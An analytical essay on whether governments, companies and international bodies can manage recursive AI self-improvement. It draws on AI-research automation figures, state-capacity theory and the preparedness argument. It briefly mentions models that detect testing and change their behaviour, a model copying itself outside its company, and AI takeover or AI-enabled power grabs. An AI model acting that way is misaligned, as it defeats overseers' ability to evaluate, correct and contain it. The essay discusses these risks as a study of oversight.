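# Can institutions manage recursive AI self-improvement? Capacity, prudence and the preparedness argument

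## Recursive self-improvement and where it stands

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

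The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and points out that Good left a step implicit, which is that the process has to repeat. Each machine has to build a successor that is better than itself at building AI. Good gave a reason to expect this but did not show how long each round takes or how much it gains. Without those, the word "unquestionably" is too strong, since the improvements could continue while getting smaller and smaller.

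An intelligence explosion is the most dramatic possible result of recursive self-improvement. In current usage, the term means a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement might instead speed up progress by a modest multiple, or fizzle out, and Ord counts all three cases as recursive self-improvement.

People also use the phrase for different arrangements of work. Sometimes they mean a single program that improves itself by rewriting its own files. AI companies today mostly take a more ordinary approach, giving AI systems part of the work of building the next model, such as writing code or running experiments, while people choose the direction and judge the results. This is automated AI research, in which AI systems do AI research and development and people do a shrinking share of it. Small precedents go back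 a decade. Ord mentions a 2016 project that used AI to find better methods for training neural networks, and a 2022 project that used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly.

In the complete version of recursive self-improvement, AI systems would run the whole research cycle, from choosing the questions to training the successor, without needing people. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, reserves the term for this case. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a system that designs and develops its own successor autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". Ord's wider usage suits a study of institutions better, because the cycle can start to speed up while people are still involved.

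### The loop in two steps

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a loop with two steps. First, better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, since a company can run many copies of a system that does a researcher's work. Second, the larger workforce produces better or cheaper AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Its coauthors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

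For example, a hypothetical company might have 1,000 human researchers and enough AI systems to do the work of 1,000 more. After a year, this workforce of 2,000 finds a way to run the AI at half the cost, so the same computers now do the work of 2,000 researchers and the total rises to 3,000. If the next halving of cost takes the same amount of work, it arrives after eight months. That doubles the AI's share again and brings the total to 5,000, so the following halving takes less than five months.

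But research tends to get harder as the easy ideas run out. Suppose each halving takes twice as much work as the one before. Then the second takes sixteen months and the third about nineteen, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. Which case real AI research resembles depends on what economists call the returns to research effort. The example also leaves out the computing power experiments use and the months a training run can take.

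Chan and colleagues focus on software because recursive self-improvement could happen fastest there. A company can use a better AI system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic, which has published some of the most detailed figures, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures measure who produced the lines, so code counts as Claude's even if an engineer described the change, read Claude's attempt and sent it back twice.

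Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, estimated how large the overstatement might be.

The main problem is that coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and that AI has not helped with the other half, thinking and planning. Kwa uses a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to the power of its share and multiplies the results. With a share of one half for coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research output.

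AI may also use more lines of code than a person to do the same thing. In an early-2025 METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines. If this inflates Anthropic's line count by a factor of 1.83, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4 times, and the gain in research output falls to roughly two times. Researchers also now produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. Kwa considers about 2.5 times a reasonable central estimate of the productivity gain from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. That estimate covers only researchers' productivity, and AI progress also depends on computing power. Under a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive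 speeds up research and development as a whole by only about 1.8 times.

Asking researchers directly does not solve the problem. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude as without AI. Anthropic expects that the real gain was lower, and there is good reason to agree, because developers in METR's trial believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

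According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. This figure is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a count of lines of code, because it measures how much of the work AI does without close human supervision. But the remaining 74% may include the decisions that everything else depends on.

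In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. People had set the goal of that test in advance. To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

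OpenAI and Google have given vaguer accounts, which Chan and colleagues quote. OpenAI says its staff use AI in "practically all parts of the company", including for training and evaluating future models. Google says its staff use AI, to differing degrees, in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. Neither statement covers how much AI speeds up the work.

### Whether progress has sped up

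A company can automate a great deal of work without improving its models any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most serious outside attempt so far to find out whether the models are improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

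The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate is fragile. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR says this drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are. Most of the test tasks also have clear answers, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

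METR was confident that growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check these judgments because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it said this evidence could help other developers. The public evidence for a doubling is therefore weaker than the evidence METR saw, and outsiders cannot tell how much weaker.

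*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's judgement that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon, and METR found no bottleneck holding progress back.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold, since their labour is only one of the things that drive progress. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, very tentatively estimates a tenfold speed-up, which is four times Kwa's estimate from July. Newer models may explain some of the difference, and Kwa counted only the help with coding, but much of it comes from their different assumptions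 about how labour and computing power combine. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Who would have to act

All these figures began as private company data, so developers would be the first to see recursive self-improvement speed up, though they might not agree on how to interpret what they saw. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR could raise this point only because Anthropic had invited it to do the review.

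Governments mostly cannot see how companies use AI in their internal research. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not properly cover this use or do not specify what companies must report. If a government did learn of a sudden acceleration, it would still have to decide whether to permit it, under laws written for slower technologies. Its decision would not bind developers in other countries, so international bodies would have a role too. Anthropic argues that a meaningful slowdown would need several leading companies, in more than one country, to stop together and check on each other. In an intelligence explosion, developers, governments and international bodies might have only months to do all of this.

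## What institutional capacity and prudence mean

An institution is a lasting body or set of rules through which people make and enforce joint decisions. Legislatures, regulators, company boards and treaties are institutions, and some are much better than others at getting things done. Political scientists have mostly studied this ability in states, where they call it state capacity, but many of their ideas also apply to companies and international bodies.

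Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two things people mean when they call a state powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. Mann's example is a Red Queen who can have someone beheaded on command but has trouble reaching anyone out of her sight, as many ancient emperors did. Modern democracies are close to the opposite. Their leaders cannot kill their opponents, but the state can deduct tax from most people's wages before they are paid.

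A state can have a good deal of both despotic and infrastructural power. Mann thought Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close, though they probably gave up some infrastructural power to gain so much despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did.

The difference would show up in an AI emergency. A president might have the authority to order every company that builds the most capable AI models to stop training immediately. The order would achieve little unless officials knew where the relevant computers were, could tell training from ordinary use and would notice if training resumed. Mann also judged capitalist democracies strong against individuals but weak against dominant groups, at least compared with most states in history. The largest AI companies may well count as a dominant group.

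Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, takes up infrastructural power and defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. According to Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on measuring governance* (2013), several critics replied that Fukuyama focuses too much on governments and ignores governance by private actors. The criticism applies to AI, because developers already make many of the important decisions.

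### Five functions

*Capacity in regulation* (Lodge and Mennicken, 2017) divides a regulator's capacity into four parts: analysing developments, organising the regulatory process, monitoring and enforcing, and bringing scattered parties together. A slightly different division suits recursive self-improvement better. Institutional capacity is the ability to see a problem, decide what to do about it, enforce the decision, coordinate with others and correct mistakes, all in the time available.

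Suppose AI systems take over most of the research at one company and its models start improving three times as fast. To notice this, a government needs the company's figures and staff who can interpret them. To decide what to do, it needs someone with the legal authority to act and a procedure that ends before the facts have changed. If it limits the training of new models, it has to enforce the limit against a company with strong reasons to get around it. It also has to coordinate with other governments, or the work may move abroad. The first limit will probably be wrong in some way, so the government has to find out whether it is too loose, too strict or aimed at the wrong thing, and change it.

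Having the right laws is only part of institutional capacity. Lodge and Mennicken note that regulators with similar statutory powers have performed rather differently, and they point to factors that formal powers don't cover, such as money, technical skill, staff numbers and access to information.

*State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2017) defines state capacity as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a state adopts and the outcomes it intends. The same policy raises the probability of its intended outcome more in a high-capacity state than in a low-capacity one. The paper argues against judging capacity by results, because if we call a government incapable when its policy fails, explaining the failure by its lack of capacity is circular. Results can also be due to luck. If recursive self-improvement stalled for technical reasons, a government that had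 done nothing would get a safe outcome without having shown any capacity.

### Prudence

A government that sets out to do something disastrous and succeeds also has high capacity under this definition. Aristotle makes the same point about individuals in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve whatever goal we set ourselves. A clever bad man can work out correctly how to get what he wants and end up with "a great evil". Practical wisdom, which translators also call prudence, requires both cleverness and a good goal.

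For institutions, prudence is sound judgement about risk, including the willingness to give up a gain when the possible loss is severe or irreversible. This is narrower than Aristotle's idea of prudence, because he thought nobody could be practically wise without being good. Prudence also differs from slowness. Aristotle repeats a common saying that one should deliberate slowly but act quickly on the conclusion, which is good advice for an intelligence explosion only if the deliberation starts well before it.

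Fukuyama cites Imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second as examples of bureaucracies with too much independence. Both countries had built excellent military services, which then took over foreign policy from the politicians. In December 1941 the Japanese navy crossed the Pacific undetected and struck the American fleet at Pearl Harbor. The attack was skillfully planned and executed, but it started a war against a country with a far larger economy, and Japan surrendered less than four years later.

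The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission had the opposite problem. In 1998 this small regulator asked publicly whether the fast-growing market in privately traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on another asset or event, needed stricter rules. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve objected, Congress temporarily barred the commission from writing new rules, and in 2000 a new law removed most of the market from its oversight. Some of these contracts helped spread the 2008 financial crisis. Governments afterwards set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for risks to the whole financial system, but the board has no enforcement power, as Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

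Hindsight makes both of these cases look easier than they were. A fair judgement of prudence depends on what people could have known when they decided, so a decision can be reckless even if it turns out well.

The political scientist Bo Rothstein doubts that execution can be separated from aims this neatly. As Fukuyama relays the objection, it is hard to believe that a state with ruthlessly efficient concentration camp guards is better governed than one whose guards take bribes. This is a good reason not to treat capacity as valuable in itself, since a highly capable government might use its reach to speed up an AI race. The example also supports keeping capacity and prudence as separate terms, since the guards' efficiency is what makes them worse.

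Fukuyama replies that nearly all governments share certain aims, such as public safety, and that one can measure how well they carry out those aims without debating the aims themselves. This works only up to a point with AI. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, but people disagree about how much medical progress or military advantage they would give up to make one slightly less likely. Some of that disagreement is about values, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a given decision was prudent.

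### Legitimacy, resilience and other neighbours

Legitimacy, in Lindvall and Teorell's sense, is a motivation to comply that people have already made their own. They keep it apart from capacity so that they can study how the two affect each other. Take a company that is deciding whether to obey a safety rule. If it cares only about its own payoffs, a threatened penalty works when

u(comply) > u(evade) − u(penalty),

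where u stands for how much the company values each option and u(penalty) for what the punishment would cost it. A company that considers the rule fair puts a higher value on complying to begin with, so a smaller penalty is enough. Legitimacy therefore makes enforcement cheaper, but a government can be legitimate and still have no inspectors.

Resilience means that an arrangement keeps working under stress, or at least fails gradually. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, gives an example of resilience without much capacity. US courts use several algorithms to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and each state chooses its own, so no single failure could bring down the whole system. But no national body monitors the tools, and the states do not share data on how well they perform, so an algorithm could make the same mistake in ten states without anyone noticing.

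Governments can also adopt AI without getting better at governing it. A tax office that answers letters with a chatbot may save money, and its staff may learn something about the technology, but it will be no better able to inspect a training run.

Technical safety is about whether an AI system behaves as intended and accepts correction. Rost's first paper describes a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government and assumes that it at least tries to do its job. Serious problems remain even then. For example, citizens could not follow its reasoning or effectively contest its decisions. Solving the technical problem would not solve the institutional one. Institutions cannot replace technical safety work either, because a regulator can forbid an unsafe system but cannot make developers meet a standard that nobody knows how to meet.

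### Capacity for what?

A country can be good at one public task and terrible at another. Fukuyama mentions "islands of excellence" in the Brazilian state that an average for the whole government would hide. He also mentions a study that measured capacity separately in more than 300 Brazilian federal agencies. Economics Observatory's *What is state capacity and why does it matter?* likewise concludes that there is "no single, unified capacity". Collecting taxes well may show that a government has money and competent staff to use elsewhere, but it does not show that the government can judge whether an AI company's research is getting out of hand.

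Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a two-part analysis in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). The first part would cover how hard it would be to control self-improving AI, and in what ways, and the second whether our civilisation would be competent enough to handle a problem of that kind. The problem has technical and political parts, and different parts of a civilisation are good at different things and may be getting better or worse, so neither difficulty nor competence is a single quantity.

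Muehlhauser lists three difficulties. Controlling a system cleverer than ourselves raises problems that nobody has solved. We may get only a few attempts, whereas people usually get things right after dozens or hundreds of failures. And competition between companies or countries rewards speed over safety. These difficulties affect different functions. Novelty mostly makes it harder to see the problem and decide what to do about it, a shortage of attempts hinders correction, and competition hinders coordination. A government with superb inspectors could be well equipped for enforcement and still fail at those other functions.

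Muehlhauser is pessimistic about competence, partly because governments fail to copy even simple policies that have worked elsewhere, such as making organ donation the default. This is weak evidence about AI, and Muehlhauser does not claim to have settled the matter, which might take a book. Organ donation is seldom a political priority, so governments may fail to act on it more from lack of attention than from lack of ability. Fukuyama makes a similar point about taxes. The United States collected far more during the two world wars than it does in peacetime, so its ordinary tax take understates its capacity. Governments might likewise do much better on AI once they saw it as an emergency, if they had time to prepare.

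How much time they need depends on how fast the problem is changing. The political scientist Karl Deutsch compared governing to steering towards a moving target, and Powell (1985) explains in *An Analysis of Congressional Process* that he described it using four quantities. Load is how far and how fast the target moves. Lag is the delay between receiving information and acting on it, gain is the size of each correction, and lead is how far ahead the government can accurately predict. More load or lag makes success less likely, and more lead makes it more likely. Gain helps up to a point, after which the government may overshoot.

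A regulator might take a year to get from the first sign of a problem to a measure that works. If AI advances at its usual pace, the measure will be one year of progress out of date when it arrives, but if AI starts advancing four times as fast, the measure will be four years of progress out of date. A forecast that let the regulator aim two years of progress ahead would halve that gap. The regulator has the same staff, budget and powers in each case, but its capacity for the task is very different.

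### Three hard cases

In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, believing that it had weapons of mass destruction, and toppled its government within weeks. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Fukuyama asks whether anyone would call the US military low-quality because it does things we disapprove of, such as invading Iraq, and surely no one would. The US government was able to enforce its decision but had failed to establish the facts behind it. Whether the evidence was ever strong enough to justify an irreversible step is a separate question of prudence. With AI, a government could also misjudge the facts or take an irreversible step on weak evidence. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is so uncertain that an official who treated one end of the range as fact could act decisively and be wrong.

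A company can be careful itself but have no power to bind its rivals. Muehlhauser borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that hockey players left to themselves almost never wore helmets, although nearly all of them would have voted for a helmet rule in a secret ballot. Playing without a helmet gives a slight advantage, which disappears when everybody does it, while the danger of injury remains. A company that pauses to investigate a worrying result is in the position of the only player wearing a helmet. Even if it has excellent judgement and full control of its own models, it has very little capacity to make the whole industry safe, although it can publish what it found to help others see the problem.

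The third case is an agency that works well but that nobody voted for. The European Commission is an unelected body with substantial power over EU member states. Governments, the European Parliament and the courts can all challenge it, but critics cited by Rost still think it faces too little real political opposition. How well it carries out its policies is a separate matter. Fukuyama leaves democracy out of his definition of governance because he thinks researchers should test how the two are linked. In practice, an agency without much democratic backing depends on people liking its results, so it becomes vulnerable when they dispute them. An AI regulator would be especially vulnerable because its greatest success might be preventing a disaster, and it would struggle to prove that the disaster had ever been likely.

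### Overseeing those who know more

In the first of the two 2026 papers, Rost argues that theories of governance rarely state one of their assumptions, cognitive comparability. This is the assumption that governors and governed have roughly similar minds, so that each can follow the other's reasons and judge the other's performance. The first paper is about an AI that governs people, and the second is about people who oversee AI. If governance requires this comparability, and AI research becomes too advanced for any human official to follow, hiring more inspectors will not help much.

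One reply is that regulators have always overseen people who know more than they do. Few legislators could run a central bank, but with help from staff economists they can check whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and eventually replace them. By early 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them in radiology. Its reviewers can still assess how well most of these narrow systems perform, and the agency can recall a device that turns out to be dangerous. Rost rates the FDA's accountability as strong.

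Rough parity between AI and human abilities is not enough for oversight, either. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, an algorithm that courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers found that it predicted little or no better than untrained volunteers, but the court still could not check how it worked because its developer treated the method as a trade secret.

These cases suggest that overseers need an independent way to check results, and the access and power to use it, more than they need to match the intelligence of those they oversee. Rost's argument is compatible with this. Rost calls a gap in ability "bounded" while overseers can still evaluate performance for themselves, and "radical" once they no longer can. But then oversight breaks down almost by definition when the gap becomes radical, and it remains unclear how far AI has to advance before that happens. Rost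 does answer a different charge of circularity, that a test taken from democratic theory was bound to fail a superintelligent ruler. Rost shows that the same test gives mixed results for existing institutions, but this does not resolve the problem with the definition of a radical gap.

AI will probably be harder to check than a central bank or a medical device. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, which a medical scanner cannot do. Trust in experts also depends on more than checking. Fukuyama observes that outsiders often cannot judge professional work, and that we give doctors and engineers discretion partly because their training teaches them to serve others. The equivalent for an AI system would be well-founded confidence in its values, and establishing that confidence is part of the technical problem.

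Losing the ability to check would also damage more than one function at once. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning and still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders, so one weak safeguard does not ruin the others. Rost expects the safeguards to weaken together under a radical gap, because they all depend on evaluating performance. An institution that could not tell whether automated research was safe would have no sound basis for a decision and no reliable way to notice its mistakes.

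It is unclear how much of this is already happening. In a second paper, Rost compares six arrangements and finds more strain where the AI is more capable, but Rost made all the ratings alone and warns that six cases cannot show what caused the pattern. The FDA has had decades to build its powers, while the companies' commitments on frontier AI are weak at least partly because the companies made them voluntary.

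## The preparedness argument and its premises

According to the preparedness argument, institutions probably won't be able to manage recursive self-improvement adequately, so they have to act before it speeds up. People had versions of this worry long before AI could write its own code, including an influential one from an astronomer thinking about extraterrestrial life.

### From aliens to AI policy

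In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978), Carl Sagan argued that we should listen for radio signals from other civilisations. A society slightly behind ours would have no radio telescopes, he reasoned, so any signal we picked up would probably come from a far more advanced one. The senders would have lived through "technological adolescence", the dangerous stage that Sagan thought humanity had reached, with its nuclear arsenals, national hatreds and damaged environment. A single message would show that a civilisation can survive that stage.

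This gave later writers the idea of a dangerous period that has an end. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, said more about how to reach that end. He imagined many civilisations discovering science and quickly gaining the power to change their worlds. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. The metaphor of adolescence doesn't prove much, though, because teenagers grow up by following a biological programme that has worked billions of times, and nobody has ever watched a civilisation mature.

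The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the worry to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compared people facing an intelligence explosion to "small children playing with a bomb", and wrote that we would not be ready for a long time. In a passage that Chace quotes in a review, Bostrom says the sensible thing is to put the bomb down gently and back out of the room. He doubted that this would happen, because there are many children and each has a separate trigger. His version differs from Sagan's in that nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and one party's restraint is not enough to prevent it.

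In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) described a more general problem, in which technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself while human wisdom "has grown only falteringly, if at all". If the gap between power and wisdom keeps growing, the risk rises even if institutions get no worse. Ord did not measure wisdom, so the claim is hard to test. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he named nuclear weapons as the first of these risks and expected engineered pandemics and unaligned AI to join them within a hundred years. He thought humanity would face its test over the next few centuries.

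MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, shorten that to about a decade. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years, while people would still think, negotiate and hold elections at the old speed. They compare this to living through all the technological change since 1925 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also list the decisions this period would bring and argue that we can't leave them all to AI.

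Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to Sagan in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to handle the power that AI will bring. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor autonomously. He also argued that restraint is difficult because AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, and that money makes even simple rules hard to impose. Quartz remarked that he was speaking "from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei benefits if people believe that Anthropic's products will soon be very powerful, so his timeline deserves more suspicion than his doubts about institutions. He still thinks the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

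By September 2026 the worry had become a specific policy claim. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments have to prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence comes in. They judge that "we are not sufficiently prepared" relative to the stakes. They don't estimate the probability of an intelligence explosion, and they acknowledge that AI might become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

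### Five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out step by step, but together their claims amount to the following:

1. Automated AI research may compress years of AI progress into months.
2. That period will force weighty choices that are hard to reverse.
3. The choices will go badly unless institutions meet some standard of capacity and prudence.
4. Institutions now fall below that standard.
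5. The gap will not close by itself in time.

Conclusion: governments, companies and international bodies should act beforehand.

The conclusion also needs an assumption missing from the list, that acting early does more good than harm. Amodei warns that regulations often backfire, especially when the technology is changing quickly, so this assumption is open to doubt.

Premise 1 depends on forecasts of research speed, and premises 4 and 5 depend on how well institutions perform and how quickly they can improve. People argue less about premises 2 and 3, perhaps because they sound obvious.

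### Which choices are hard to reverse?

MacAskill and Moorhouse define "grand challenges" as developments whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life. Their list ranges from new weapons to the ownership of other star systems. A grand challenge supports premise 2 only if it requires a decision during the fast period that is hard to undo, and some of their examples meet this condition much better than others.

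Automated armies pass this test fairly well. A dictator today depends on soldiers, police and officials, who can desert or refuse to shoot. If AI systems did those jobs with total obedience, the dictator would no longer face that risk. An elected leader could also misuse such a force, as could a company that built its own. The important decision comes earlier, when someone settles whose orders a military AI will follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an AI instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president. Its designers have to decide what it does when the two seem to conflict, and how sure it must be before it refuses an order.

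A wrong answer could be close to permanent. People usually get rid of a bad regime by withdrawing their cooperation or using force, but a regime backed by AI wouldn't need their cooperation and would have most of the force. Its AI supporters would never lose faith, because it could copy them unchanged. Robots and drones take time to build, which offers some protection, and Chan and colleagues note that checks on power may survive if the technology spreads widely. But the choice could come early, because a human power grab probably needs less advanced AI than an AI takeover does, since the AI would be helping people who already have some power.

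Nobody knows what makes something conscious, so companies may create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether any of them can suffer. Asking the systems won't settle the question, because companies have commercial reasons both to build companions that act as if they have feelings and to train AI workers to deny having any. AI systems have no legal rights by default, so doing nothing means choosing to leave them without any. If they can suffer and the law treats them as property, the result could resemble factory farming. If governments instead give every copy a vote, most political power goes to whichever systems copy themselves fastest.

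A legislature could hardly take the vote back from AIs once their copies made up most of the electorate. It could grant them rights later, as countries did when they abolished slavery, though abolition took generations and came too late for most enslaved people. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a good case that this choice is important. But rapid AI progress may not force a final answer, since governments could start with limited protections and put off the question of voting until they understood more.

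The ownership of space is the weakest of the three examples, though its consequences might last longest. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a country that used a brief technological lead to claim resources elsewhere in the Solar System could dominate the others without attacking them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first settlers would keep them indefinitely.

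But settling space requires rockets and factories first, so nobody has to divide up the galaxy during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily, so that people can think about the division with the help of better AI. The urgent choice would then be whether to agree to wait. Even that would take a treaty, and a bad treaty could persist, since the most recent significant agreement on space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

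The examples of armies and space also depend on AI speeding up the rest of technology. Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman AI might not speed it up much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval all take time. Premise 2 holds even without this speedup, because some of the hard choices concern AI research itself. A company whose models improve every month has to keep deciding whether to train the next one, how widely to use it internally and how much of the oversight to hand to other AI systems. If one of those models copied itself to computers outside the company, nobody could be sure of finding every copy.

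Any list of future challenges will be partly wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the challenges of the following century. This is a reason to put more effort into general abilities, such as noticing problems early and correcting mistakes, than into detailed plans for specific threats like asteroids.

### How good do institutions have to be?

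Premise 3 cannot mean that weak institutions guarantee disaster. The institutions of 1925 were not especially wise, but MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world that emerged from the chaos and tragedy of the following century richer, freer and more knowledgeable.

They did have more time, however. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasted thirteen days. At ten times the speed, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if he and the others had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one man's opinion about a hypothetical,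 but he was well placed to judge.

Premise 3 is more plausible as a claim about probability. Below some level of capacity and prudence, a good outcome depends mostly on luck. Nobody has shown where that level is, and it must depend on how hard it will be to control AI. Anyone who claims that today's institutions fall short therefore has to specify how much capacity and prudence they would need.

### Would aligned AI be enough?

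Many people who expect superintelligent AI think that all that matters is alignment, the technical problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals we intend. They reason that if alignment fails, the AI will take over and no other preparation will help, and that if it succeeds, the AI can solve the remaining problems better than any group of people could.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. They see little point in a large manual search for new drugs now if AI will soon do it much faster, and they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later. But some problems have to be dealt with before superintelligence arrives. A small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. Nobody could then ask a superintelligent AI to restore the balance of power, because the group would control the AI too. Alignment could help the group, since an AI that reliably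 does what its owner wants would also do what a bad owner wants. Amodei pictures powerful AI as a country of 50 million geniuses, and says it is in effect "a country of mercenaries" if the geniuses simply follow instructions.

Some agreements also have to come before superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise each other in advance that whichever builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They compare a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources with a 20% chance of having all of it. The expected share is the same, but most people would prefer the guarantee. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for example, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. A country that has already won the race no longer needs the guarantee, so it has no reason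 to sign.

The winner would also have a reason to break a promise it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that making such promises credible is very hard, although they hope AI could help. Their example shows why the timing matters, but not that such a deal would hold.

Aligned AI also helps only those who have it and listen to it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best publicly available models. Politicians already choose advisers partly for their loyalty, and they might choose an AI that flatters them. However, good AI advice might arrive early and officials might use it, and institutions could then improve faster than anyone expects. That would be a reason to doubt premise 5, but the choices would still depend on how good the institutions were.

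### Would one careful company be enough?

Perhaps very few people will make the most important decisions. If one company is ahead when AI research speeds up, its leaders could hold back a dangerous model, set the AI to work on safety and share the findings without help from a legislature. Individuals have mattered this much before. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who wrongly believed that war had begun was ready to launch a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

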